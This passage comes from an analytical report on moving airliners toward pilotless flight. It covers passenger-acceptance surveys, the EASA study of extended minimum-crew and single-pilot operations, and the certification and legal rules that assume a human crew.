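The four questions measure different things. Someone who feels less safe may still board, and someone who is "less likely" to fly may have been certain to fly before. Unions also have an interest in the answer, which can affect how they word their questions. In 2018 ALPA had the polling company Ipsos tell Americans that a bill would spend tax dollars to help airlines eliminate a pilot from cargo flights, as a first step to removing all pilots. Ipsos' *Few Would be Comfortable with Flying on Pilotless Airliners* reports that 69% opposed the bill, as one would expect after that description. But the two university surveys also found reluctance, so union sponsorship probably did not create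 it.

There is little sign that passengers' reluctance to fly without pilots is fading. Nearly everyone in the Kingston sample was under 35, and 23% of them said they would board a pilotless plane. In 2017, UBS found slightly greater willingness among people of the same ages. The samples and wording differ too much to show that willingness has declined, but neither survey supports the idea that a new generation will simply accept pilotless flight.

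### Experiments that vary the crew

Surveys usually ask about one crew arrangement, but Stephen Rice, Scott Winter and their colleagues in Florida have run a series of online experiments that describe the same flight with different crews. This makes it easier to see what matters to people.

In *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014) asked 104 Americans and 97 Indians to imagine a flight between two cities on an aircraft with a human pilot aboard, a human pilot on the ground, or a fully autonomous autopilot. Participants rated their comfort, trust and willingness from −3 to +3. Both nationalities rated the pilot aboard positively and the other two options negatively, and Americans' ratings were more extreme in both directions.

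The type of pilot had an effect size of 0.70, compared with 0.25 for who was travelling and 0.10 for nationality. People were most reluctant when the passenger was their own child. These effect sizes are partial eta squared, which is the variation in ratings that a factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Psychologists often call 0.14 large. The figure for type of pilot is high partly because each person rated every type, which removes much of the variation between people and draws attention to the contrast between pilots.

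People rated the remote pilot no better than the computer, which suggests that a remote supervisor may not reassure passengers once the cockpit is empty. Winter, Rice and colleagues (2015) found something similar when they compared two pilots in the cockpit, one in the cockpit and one on the ground, and two on the ground. Participants strongly opposed having both pilots on the ground, although most accepted it for cargo.

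It is less clear whether passengers mind losing one of two pilots. Rice told Inside Science's *Will Passengers Ever Fly on Pilotless Planes?* (2017) that people are "semi-OK" with it. Petersen's *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?* (2023) reports a poll for an Australian pilots' association in which 89% of 1,022 adults said they would feel less safe with one pilot. But in *Measuring willingness to fly onboard aircraft equipped with two pilots* (2024), Hanaran, Angelo and colleagues found almost no difference in willingness to fly. Their 254 online participants gave average ratings of 1.01 for two pilots, 0.97 for one, and 0.96 for one with artificial intelligence. Participants who weren't paying attention could also produce such similar ratings, so this is weak evidence that people don't care. The study also didn't test a cockpit without pilots.

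Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018), in *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, varied the weather, wind and distance of a flight with no pilot on board, though a pilot on the ground could take over in an emergency. The 161 Americans were generally unwilling to fly except in perfect conditions, while the 137 Indians were generally willing except on a long flight in snow and strong wind. Among Americans, the effect size was 0.33 for weather, 0.31 for wind and 0.12 for distance. Passengers would therefore want the most reassurance about bad weather, where the software's track record would be most limited.

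Participants also explained their answers in comments on the advantages and disadvantages of an autopilot. Among the comments on advantages, 64% of the American ones and 43% of the Indian ones mentioned less human error or fatigue. Among those on disadvantages, 54% of the American ones and 80% of the Indian ones concerned the lack of a pilot, especially in an emergency, and another 30% of the American ones were about hacking, reliability or trust. Many people therefore accept that software makes fewer mistakes on an ordinary day but still want a pilot in case something breaks, which is roughly the argument safety researchers make for keeping one.

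*Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration* (Rice and Winter, 2015) reports two studies in which anger, fear and happiness accounted for much of the link between the type of cockpit crew and willingness to fly. Accident rates may not do much to reassure someone who is frightened by an empty cockpit.

### How supervised flights might win people over

A supervised stage could change passengers' minds by building a public safety record, making the software familiar, and giving pilots a reason to vouch for it.

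The Kingston study has the most encouraging figures on how a good safety record would affect passengers' willingness to fly. Only 23% of its participants would board a pilotless aircraft, but 78% said they would be likely or highly likely to if such aircraft had a better safety record than those flown by people. When asked what would influence them most, 223 of the 312 chose a proven safety record, compared with 156 who chose cost. If they meant what they said, most of the resistance comes from a lack of evidence and could disappear.

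Familiarity seems to help too. In the survey by Cotton and colleagues, 20% of respondents said they would be comfortable being among the first to ride in an air taxi, 46% after the service had run for about a year, and 62% after about five years. Respondents were predicting how they would feel in the future. The question was also about air taxis in general, and they had just read that these would probably have a pilot at first.

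Pilots' endorsement of the software might persuade people more than a regulator's certificate. Of the groups the poll asked about, Americans had the most confidence in pilots to keep flying safe and the least in the federal government, according to AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025). The poll was taken in February 2025, soon after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington.

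Pilots are not inclined to endorse pilotless aircraft. Fourteen of the 15 pilots in the Kingston study agreed that automation had made flying safer, but 12 opposed removing pilots entirely, and only one thought that pilotless aircraft could match human decisions in an emergency. They most wanted to see backup systems that had been shown to work. About 70% also saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to their jobs. Other aviation professionals are cautious too. EASA asked them about eight imagined uses of AI, and Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7, with two thirds rejecting at least one use. Monitoring pilots would know the software better than anyone, but by endorsing it they would help to end their own profession.

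### Who gets the credit for a safe flight

All three routes depend on passengers crediting the software for the safe flights. With two pilots in the cockpit, passengers could just as reasonably credit the crew.

The 78% in the Kingston study were responding to a record better than that of human-operated aircraft. Supervised flights cannot produce quite that record, because pilots may have rescued some of them. An airline could publish its analysis of every intervention, but few passengers would read it, and news coverage would probably focus on the rescues.

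*Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports that fewer than 10% of people in the Ansys survey knew how much of a flight the autopilot already handles. Once told, 36% said they would feel safer on an autonomous plane. This suggests that telling passengers could help somewhat, though most people did not say they would feel safer.

For decades, autopilots have safely flown much of each trip while pilots watch, which is in effect the proposed supervised stage. Yet about three quarters of people in the ITF survey would still be uncomfortable without a pilot. Either passengers never learned what the autopilot was doing, or they learned and gave the pilots the credit. A supervised stage that looked the same from the cabin would probably leave most passengers still uncomfortable with flying without a pilot.

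Starting with pilots as monitors might even make it harder to remove them later. An airline selling supervised flights to nervous customers would naturally advertise that two experienced pilots were watching at all times. After ten years of such advertising, passengers would have good reason to believe that the pilots made the software safe.

Cabin crew might make passengers more willing to fly without pilots. Cotton and colleagues asked people about sharing an air taxi with strangers. They found that 28% would be comfortable with a pilot aboard, 23% with a professional crew member but no pilot, and only 8% with neither. Much of the reassurance evidently came from having somebody in charge. A pilotless airliner would still carry cabin crew, who could be visibly trained to deal with emergencies and talk to people on the ground. However, the effect on an airliner could be smaller, because the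 question mixed the fear of flying without a pilot with the discomfort of being shut in with strangers.

An airline could test this cheaply during the supervised stage. It could tell passengers on randomly chosen flights that software had flown them from gate to gate, tell passengers on the other flights nothing, and ask both groups a month later whether they would fly without pilots. If the informed passengers were no more willing, the airline would know that the supervised stage was not persuading them.

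### What people do after they have ridden

Nobody can yet survey passengers who have flown on a pilotless airliner, so the best evidence comes from driverless vehicles. That evidence is weaker than the frequent comparisons between the two suggest, because researchers have seldom surveyed the same people before and after riding in one.

Lifts are the oldest case of passengers accepting the removal of an operator. Push-button lifts existed by the 1890s, but many large buildings kept operators for another half century. Owners switched quickly after the Second World War, partly because a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers had shown how much depended on them. Manufacturers added emergency telephones and prominent stop buttons to calm passengers. Hardly anyone now thinks about riding without an operator, so acceptance can become complete, but the owners made the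 decision and passengers going to high floors had little alternative.

Evidence from driverless metros is similar. Hundreds of thousands of people a day kept riding Paris Line 1 after its drivers were removed, but many had no other convenient way to get to work. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a member of staff aboard. London's self-driving trains have nearly always carried staff, so the result is consistent with familiarity helping, but also with the worry that people get used to the staff as well as the automation.

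Most Londoners are uncomfortable with self-driving cars, even though they tend to believe that these will one day be as safe as cars driven by people, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* Some objections to automation have nothing to do with safety, so no number of safe flights would remove them. Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars, and Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they fear job losses most.

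Robotaxis are the best evidence, because people can easily take something else. GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that support for robotaxis rose from under half of the city's voters in 2023 to about two thirds in 2025, as Waymo's cars became a common sight. Many of those voters had presumably seen the cars but never ridden in one. Nationally, people may be warming to self-driving cars, but many remain reluctant, according to *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026). Peter Garrison, a columnist for FLYING Magazine, describes an unadventurous friend who felt perfectly comfortable after a few minutes in a Waymo. The magazine's *Pilotless* calls this "a triumph of experience over imagination". But riders are mostly people who were willing to get in, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how those who refused would feel.

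Waymo has grown to half a million rides a week even though much of the public still distrusts it. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *What factors predict the type of person who is willing to fly*, argue that a significant share of people would fly without pilots and could be the early adopters. An airline with ten flights a day on a route might fill one or two pilotless flights from the willing quarter of passengers, but with only one flight a day it would have to persuade nearly everyone.

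### What an accident would do

In late 2017, 63% of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. By April 2018, after the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe and a fatal Tesla crash, the figure had risen to 73%, though most drivers had never been near such a car. It was still 71% early the next year.

More people become nervous about flying after accidents than change their travel plans. Green Horizons Traveler (2026) reproduces results from a YouGov survey for the travel website The Points Guy, in which 46% of American flyers said recent safety incidents had made them more nervous. Only 3% of those aware of the incidents were cancelling trips and 5% were delaying them, although 13% said they were choosing another form of transport. However, these people were nervous about airlines with a long safety record, which pilotless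 flights would not have at first.

During the supervised stage, the monitoring pilots would probably take much of the blame. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues described to volunteers fatal crashes of cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one had made a mistake, the volunteers blamed that one. When both had, they blamed the machine less. If a monitoring pilot fails to catch a software error, both the pilot and the software have made a mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they hardly controlled.

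The courts treated the Tempe crash in much the same way. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, though federal investigators had also criticised the company. Blaming the pilots for an accident, even one the software caused, would protect the software's reputation and could make the public more willing to accept the pilots' removal. It would also give pilots another reason not to endorse the arrangement.

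If an airliner without pilots crashed, people could not blame a pilot. Every aircraft of the type would carry the same software, so passengers could reasonably worry about all of them, and regulators might ground the whole fleet. Experience with robotaxis suggests that the public can distinguish between companies. General Motors gave up Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024, about a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo kept growing. But two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, so the industry could much less easily carry on if one of them failed.

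"If there are no spectacular accidents, people will accept it," Rice told Inside Science. That condition would be hard to meet even if pilotless aircraft were as safe as today's airliners. Airlines now have about eight fatal accidents a year, so at the same rate, pilotless aircraft that made a tenth of all flights would have one about every 15 months. A regulator might accept that record even if the public did not.

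### Choice and consent

The first airline to remove its pilots would lose more in fares than it saved on pilots if one passenger in ten stayed away and it flew the same flights. By ATI's figures, pilots account for at most about 9% of an airline's operating costs excluding fuel. Lower fares would bring some passengers back. In focus groups for *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019), people thought substantial savings might persuade passengers to fly with one pilot. But UBS expected full automation to cut fares by only around 10%, and half of its respondents would not have bought a pilotless ticket even if it were cheaper.

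Passengers' power to refuse shrinks as more airlines remove pilots. Someone who refuses to fly without pilots can pick another carrier while most still have them, but not once every flight on the route is pilotless. High take-up at that point would not be evidence of consent. Some people never get a choice, including young children and anyone living under the flight path.

Airlines in the United States and the European Union must tell passengers which carrier will operate their flight, but not whether an autopilot will land it. For disclosure about a pilotless flight to be meaningful, airlines would have to tell passengers before they pay that no pilot is aboard, who on the ground can intervene, how many other aircraft that person is watching, and what happens if the link to the ground fails. Airlines also swap aircraft at short notice, so passengers who had booked a flight with pilots would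 need the right to a refund or a free change if the replacement had none. American Airlines and United offered something similar when the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service, letting passengers who did not want to fly on it change their flights without charge.

Passengers on supervised flights would be helping to test the software, which raises the question of consent. American law requires commercial spaceflight operators to tell paying passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and to get their signed consent. Airline passengers sign nothing because a regulator has already judged the aircraft on their behalf, and few of them could assess the software anyway. Consent could not make up for a weak safety case. But an airline that kept quiet about the software to avoid alarming passengers would be using them in a test they did not know about, and they would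 not become familiar with autonomous flight, as the supervised flights were meant to ensure.

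## Going from two pilots to one

Airlines could remove one pilot first, so that passengers don't have to accept an empty cockpit all at once. In 2018 Charles Toups, then Boeing's head of research, expected one-pilot jets to start with cargo flights and thought it would take a couple of decades to persuade passengers to board one. Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, took an interest in a smaller first step called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which both pilots stay aboard and one rests during the cruise. Zon and Roelen (2025) report in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that manufacturers see eMCO as a possible step toward single-pilot flights.

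The cruise is the natural place to start. The autopilot already does the flying, a crew usually has minutes to deal with a problem, and if the pilot at the controls falls ill, another pilot resting nearby can take over. Airlines could also save money before anyone has built an airliner that can fly without pilots. The longest flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can be at the controls while the others sleep. With extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests, two pilots might be enough for some of those routes. In 2021 Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on such flights in the A350, with a target of 2025, though it had not committed to being the first customer. Lufthansa had also worked on the idea but had no plans to use it.

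### How an eMCO flight would run

Both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and climb. Once in cruise, they could start an eMCO period only if the autopilot was on, the aircraft had no significant fault, and they expected no bad weather or airspace problem ahead. They would first brief each other on the state of the aircraft, the route for the next two hours or so, what the lone pilot should do if something breaks, and what the situation should be when the other pilot returns.

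One pilot then rests for 120 to 150 minutes while the other flies, handles the radio and watches the systems alone. If a fault appears or the workload becomes too high, the lone pilot wakes the other one. Otherwise the resting pilot wakes at the planned time, waits for any grogginess to pass, reads up on what has happened, and joins a second briefing before returning to work. These steps must fit into the 150 minutes, so one simulator trial left only 130 for sleep.

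Airline pilots already nap in their seats under rules for "controlled rest". European guidance limits a nap to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes in which the pilot should not take control. Hilditch (2020) followed 44 pilots at a long-haul airline and found that they took controlled rest on 46% of 239 flights. Controlled rest already leaves one pilot alone and awake at the controls, but it is a remedy for unexpected tiredness, while extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would schedule a much longer absence in advance.

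### What the EASA study did

EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls, and published the results in June 2025. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR led the work, with its German counterpart DLR and the consultancy Deep Blue. The researchers compared how a normal crew and a lone pilot would handle a long list of situations, from thunderstorms and fuel leaks to unruly passengers. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, 6,300 usable survey responses from European pilots, and two simulator experiments.

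In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had nine crews fly an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew faced two emergencies that began while the captain was away resting. In one, a passenger became steadily sicker on the way to Buenos Aires. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland, the first while the co-pilot was alone and the second just as the captain sat down again.

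The other experiment, described in Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (2025), was about sleep. Five crews reported to an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning. The co-pilots slept in their seats with electrodes on their faces while the captains flew alone. Two crews completed the full two and a half hours. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, and a simulated engine fire began three minutes later.

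### Noticing that a pilot is ill

Today each pilot watches the other. A pilot should suspect that a colleague is incapacitated, or no longer fit to fly, if the colleague fails to respond properly to two calls, or to one call while the aircraft strays from its expected path. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen use that average as the standard a machine would have to meet, but it is a rough guide at best because it comes from a single old experiment.

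Pilots rarely become completely incapacitated. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, from a study of American airline pilots in the 1990s. At that rate, the world's airlines, which fly about 80 million hours a year, would have about 36 cases annually. Milder incapacitation seems to be far more common. Surveyed pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, although the survey didn't define the term and many probably meant tiredness.

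No sensor yet matches a second pilot at noticing that a colleague is asleep or incapacitated. A camera can track drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light interfere with it. Movement disturbs heart-rate monitors, and few pilots would agree to wear electrodes on every flight. A sensitive system gives false alarms, but a less sensitive one may not sound until a pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes. European privacy law may also stop airlines from collecting the medical data.

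Instead, a computer could monitor the pilot's actions. Boeing already offers a system that displays a message when nobody has touched certain switches for a set time. But in cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time, so the system would need to prompt the pilot for a response periodically, like the vigilance button in a train cab. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that interval is ten times the 90-second average, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

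The researchers tested none of these methods in the simulators. A trial would have required an actor to play the sick pilot, and the team chose to study other events (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*).

A second pilot does not protect against something that affects both pilots. In 2005 the two pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and everyone aboard died. Without automation, a sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder to survive under eMCO. At 35,000 feet people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask. An aircraft that descended by itself would help an eMCO crew and could also help an ordinary crew.

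### The first half hour after waking

People think less clearly just after they wake, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen say it can last up to 35 minutes. The figure comes from laboratory research on healthy adults, and Dorothee Fischer of DLR said at the study's second workshop that none of the experiments she had reviewed involved pilots.

In the A320 trial, the engine fire began about four minutes after the co-pilots woke. The newly woken crews carried out the urgent steps about as quickly as the crews who had been awake for an hour. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers mainly measured speed, which sleep inertia affects less than accuracy. The co-pilots with usable recordings had also slept for less than 40 minutes and woken from light sleep. Even so, one of the three co-pilots judged himself unfit to help, and his captain had to deal with the fire alone.

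The captains who had stayed awake may have been the bigger worry. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. One pointed out that in an emergency, a tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than a groggy one who had just woken. But the pilots had slept for less than four hours beforehand and weren't allowed coffee during the flight, and the experiment had no normal crews for comparison, so it can't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

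### Decisions without a second opinion

The A350 trial shows more clearly what a lone pilot misses. In eight of the 18 flights, the co-pilot started a diversion to another airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In four of those eight, the crew later changed the decision. One co-pilot had picked Lisbon, where a closed runway direction would have meant landing with a strong tailwind, and recognized the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot while handling the first hydraulic failure, but switched it back on after a warning sounded.

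Waiting for the captain also has a drawback. One co-pilot kept flying towards Iceland, away from the British airports, so that the captain could help decide. Under the trial's rules, a returning captain could only catch up on the situation for the first 15 minutes, but in 11 of the 18 flights the captain didn't fully obey. Captains are responsible for the aircraft, and few will watch an emergency from their own seat without joining in. The safety of eMCO can't depend on a rule that crews break this often.

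Co-pilots also said they would hesitate to wake a captain for something that might prove minor. Clear criteria reduce this hesitation. All nine called the captain back within three minutes of the first hydraulic warning, but their timing varied much more with the sick passenger, who got worse gradually.

Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that replaces the check by a second pilot. A lone pilot can recheck a decision, but someone who overlooked a closed runway once may well overlook it again. Computers could take over some of the checking. In the simulator, crews had to type each failure into the tablet that calculates landing distance, but the aircraft could send that information to the tablet automatically. Several pilots wanted a system that proposed diversion airports, as Airbus's DragonFly and Optimate projects are meant to do.

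The study also found that toilet breaks are an obstacle. Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than two hours apart on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half. A pilot who couldn't wait would leave the aircraft to a colleague who had just woken. This would happen far more often than a heart attack, and it was part of the reason most of the A320 crews wanted shorter rest periods.

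### What the conclusion covers

Zon and Roelen conclude that a level of safety equivalent to that of today's flights with two pilots at the controls "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO. In its summary, EASA adds that this conclusion holds with the current cockpit design as the reference and within the limits of the research.

Those qualifications matter because nobody had proposed flying eMCO in today's cockpits. Manufacturers told the researchers that the aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and reduce the workload, but gave no details. The researchers couldn't estimate how much these systems would help, so the study doesn't show that eMCO in a new cockpit would be unsafe. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that EASA found "unacceptable risks", a stronger conclusion than the agency reached. Still, the manufacturers have to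 describe their equipment to show that it works.

The experiments were also small. Fourteen crews are enough to reveal a problem but not to measure how often it occurs. Fischer and colleagues wanted 20 pilots for the sleep trial but had recruited only ten after ten months. The work was unpaid and began in the middle of the night, and eMCO is a sensitive subject among pilots. In the A350 trial, the "resting" captains waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and didn't sleep. So neither experiment tested the combination that matters most, a pilot who wakes from deep sleep at night and has to help with a difficult failure.

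### Does one pilot already require the capability for none?

With eMCO, the software has to keep the aircraft safe only until the resting pilot takes over. SiPO has one pilot for the whole flight, so there is no resting pilot to take over. According to FAA figures for the 1980s, pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled US airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely each time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with one pilot.

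In *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) consider what must happen if the only pilot collapses. Something has to detect this, immediately if the aircraft is near the ground. The software may then have to complete or abandon a takeoff, choose an airport, fly there and land. They conclude that "the aircraft must be capable of autonomous flight", and that the pilot would mainly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened.

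A flight attendant or an off-duty pilot could also serve as a backup and land the aircraft, but the airline would have to carry a trained person on every flight and keep that person in practice. Another option is a co-pilot on the ground, as in distributed crewing, who could land the aircraft over a secure data link. Giving each flight its own ground pilot throughout would save the airline little, because it would still employ two pilots per flight. A ground pilot covering several flights would face the same long quiet periods and sudden emergencies as a monitoring pilot. An airliner that someone can land from the ground is also close to needing nobody aboard.

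| What the aircraft must do without a pilot's help | eMCO | One pilot throughout | No pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that the pilot is incapacitated | Yes | Yes, almost instantly near the ground | Not needed |
| Stay safe in cruise | Until the resting pilot takes over | After a collapse | On every flight |
| Complete or abandon a takeoff | No | After a collapse | On every flight |
| Choose an airport and land | No | After a collapse | On every flight |
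| Deal with faults that no checklist covers | No | Only if the pilot has also collapsed | Whenever they occur |

A single-pilot aircraft needs many of the same automated functions as a pilotless one, but they can be much less reliable. Suppose the only pilot collapses 0.45 times per million hours and the aircraft crashes whenever the backup fails. To keep such crashes below one in a billion hours, the backup must fail in fewer than one in 450 collapses. Software that flies every flight can fail fatally only once in about five million two-hour flights if it is to match today's rate of one fatal accident in ten million hours. Garmin's Emergency Autoland shows that this kind of backup is possible on small aircraft, although an airliner's would have to handle far more.

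This calculation assumes that the backup takes over only when it should. A monitor that wrongly classed a pilot as unfit once in 1,000 hours would produce more than 2,000 false alarms for every real collapse. The system would need to let healthy pilots, but not confused ones, cancel the takeover, and it may be hard for a computer to tell them apart.

One-pilot flights are therefore a real intermediate step for engineers, but they would be a poor test of pilotless flight. Even if every airliner in the world had only one pilot, the backup would be needed only about 36 times a year. By the rule of three, 36 successful landings would show only that the backup fails less than about 8% of the time. The supervised stage would test the same software on every flight.

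Airlines could fix this by letting the software fly routinely while the single pilot watched. But then only one pilot, instead of two, would be monitoring the software at the start, when people knew least about it. It would make more sense to run the software with two pilots aboard first. Some of the money spent on one-pilot flight would also be wasted if the last pilot later left, because an empty cockpit doesn't need a system to detect a sleeping pilot.

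The best reason to keep one pilot is that software is weakest at handling faults nobody anticipated (the last row of the table). Such a fault would seldom occur just when the pilot was incapacitated, so an aircraft with capable software and one alert pilot might be safer than one with the software alone. But the pilot would have to stay alert through thousands of uneventful flights, which people do badly, and would have no colleague to notice a lapse.

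### Unions, manufacturers and airlines

Pilots' unions read the study as a victory. A union statement reproduced in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* calls it "a clear validation" of their concerns, though "not a final verdict". The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, told FLYER that the single-pilot idea had stalled for now. Its technical director, Juan-Carlos Lozano, called the push for eMCO "commercially driven" and said that new cockpit technology should add to a two-pilot crew, not replace either pilot.

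He is right that eMCO doesn't solve a safety problem. But commercial motives don't make an arrangement unsafe, since airlines also saved money when they removed flight engineers. The unions have an interest too, because eMCO would mean fewer pilots on long flights. Their safety objections largely match what the researchers found, but the two are not fully independent. Lozano sat on the study's consultation group for IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, and the researchers distributed their survey partly through unions.

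The medical evidence also overlaps. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) calls for a new way of assessing the risk of incapacitation before eMCO begins. It closely follows a journal article by Simons (2025), who had also helped write the study's report on incapacitation. The argument is still sound, because medical standards for airline pilots assume that a colleague can take over, and with eMCO that colleague may be asleep. Roelen and colleagues estimate that a sudden, complete collapse is roughly 20 to 50 times more likely at 55 to 64 than under 45, so the risk would depend considerably on the age of the pilot left alone.

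Airbus had identified most of the difficulties before the study reported them. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, Airbus said in a December 2022 presentation that its aims included detecting incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. Airbus and its critics therefore agree on much of what a lone pilot would need. They disagree about whether Airbus can provide it. Airbus has the most information on that question, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer.

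Whether eMCO saves airlines money depends on limits on pilots' working hours as well as on technology. Zon and Roelen assumed that Europe would keep its present limits on duty time, so they expected no economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training but could not schedule two pilots for longer flights. Relaxing the limits would create the saving, but a flight might then be unable to reach its destination if a pilot's rest was interrupted. Pilots in the A350 trial feared that waking a colleague could force them to land somewhere else. That would give a lone pilot who was unsure about a warning light a strong reason to delay calling for help.

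EASA handled the subject cautiously. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the agency asked the researchers to stop updating their website and kept them out of public events. The closing presentation, planned as a public event for at least 50 people, became a restricted one for 28. EASA still published the full reports, including the unflattering details, so the secrecy probably did more harm to public trust than to the science.

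### What regulators have planned since

In the 2025 edition of its European Plan for Aviation Safety, EASA shifted its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It says a "smart cockpit" might one day support smaller crews if it can reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and guard against security threats. Security matters because the Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft while alone in the cockpit, and extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would leave one pilot alone for hours. EASA will consider smaller crews only after the technology has proved beneficial on two-pilot flights, and its summary of the study gives no date for that.

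Research on one-pilot flights still receives European funding. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a project called RESPONSE is working on autonomous systems to help when a lone pilot is incapacitated, and on what such flights would mean for air traffic controllers.

The FAA and ICAO, the United Nations' aviation body, took part in the study's final workshop in January 2025, but this did not commit either of them to the study's conclusions. Their views will matter because eMCO is intended for long flights that cross many borders, so European approval alone would be of limited use to an airline.

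EASA's order of work has the practical advantage that pilot-monitoring systems can be tested without anyone flying alone. When a system warns that a pilot on a two-pilot flight is drowsy or ill, the other pilot can say whether it was right. A few years of such flights would show how often the system gives false alarms and how many real cases it misses.

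## Deciding when the last pilot can leave

Even a regulator that trusted the flight software would have to change the law before an airliner could fly with fewer than two pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (2010) requires every US airline to use at least two, and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, showed the rule still in force in February 2026. The rule also applies to cargo flights. Certifying an airliner for one pilot would not exempt the airline, which must meet both the minimum in the aircraft's manual and the general minimum of two.

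Operators of smaller aircraft have more freedom. eCFR's *Composition of flight crew*, the US rule for charter and commuter operators, requires a second pilot only if the aircraft has ten or more passenger seats, so a Caravan carrying parcels needs just one. The European rule of the same name requires two pilots on all turbojets, and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats, when they fly at night or under the instrument rules that airliners normally follow.

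US airline rules already show two ways the law can stop requiring a crew member. Where an airline can't reliably fix an aircraft's position for more than an hour, it must carry either a navigator or approved navigation equipment. Aircraft types certified before 1964 must carry a flight engineer if they weigh more than 80,000 pounds, and for later types the FAA decides during certification whether one is needed. Lawmakers could take either approach with pilots, for example by requiring two pilots or flight software that meets a stated standard.

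They would have to amend many other rules too. In *Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022), the pilots' union ALPA lists some that assume a crew, including limits on duty hours and a design rule about reaching the controls from the pilots' seats. ALPA wants to keep these rules, but its list is just as useful to anyone who wants to change them. Congress has so far concentrated on speeding up the certification of air taxis and similar new aircraft, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes bills in both chambers that would do this.

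### How certification counts on the crew

Pilots also appear throughout an airliner's safety analysis. The manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail. It grades each failure by its effects, including those on the crew, and worse failures have to be rarer.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | About one in 1,000 flight hours |
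| Major | Much more work for the pilots, and smaller safety margins | One in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that the pilots may make mistakes or leave tasks unfinished | One in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | One in a billion |

Much of the middle column would not apply without pilots. Analysts may also rate a failure as no worse than major only because they assume that the crew will notice it and respond correctly. Boeing rated unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's nose-down software as major based on such an assumption, and two crews then did not respond as the company had expected.

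CustomsMobile also reproduces the FAA's criteria for crew size. The FAA considers the workload in an emergency and how far the aircraft can isolate a fault without the crew's help. Where the operating rules require two pilots, it also considers what happens if one collapses, so one pilot must be able to manage a two-pilot airliner in an emergency. This doesn't show that the airliner needs only one pilot, because the second is there to take over if the first collapses.

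### One failure, with and without pilots

An airliner typically measures its speed with three tubes that face the oncoming air. If one reading differs from the other two, the computers ignore it. If ice blocks two or three tubes at once, the computers may no longer be able to identify a correct reading.

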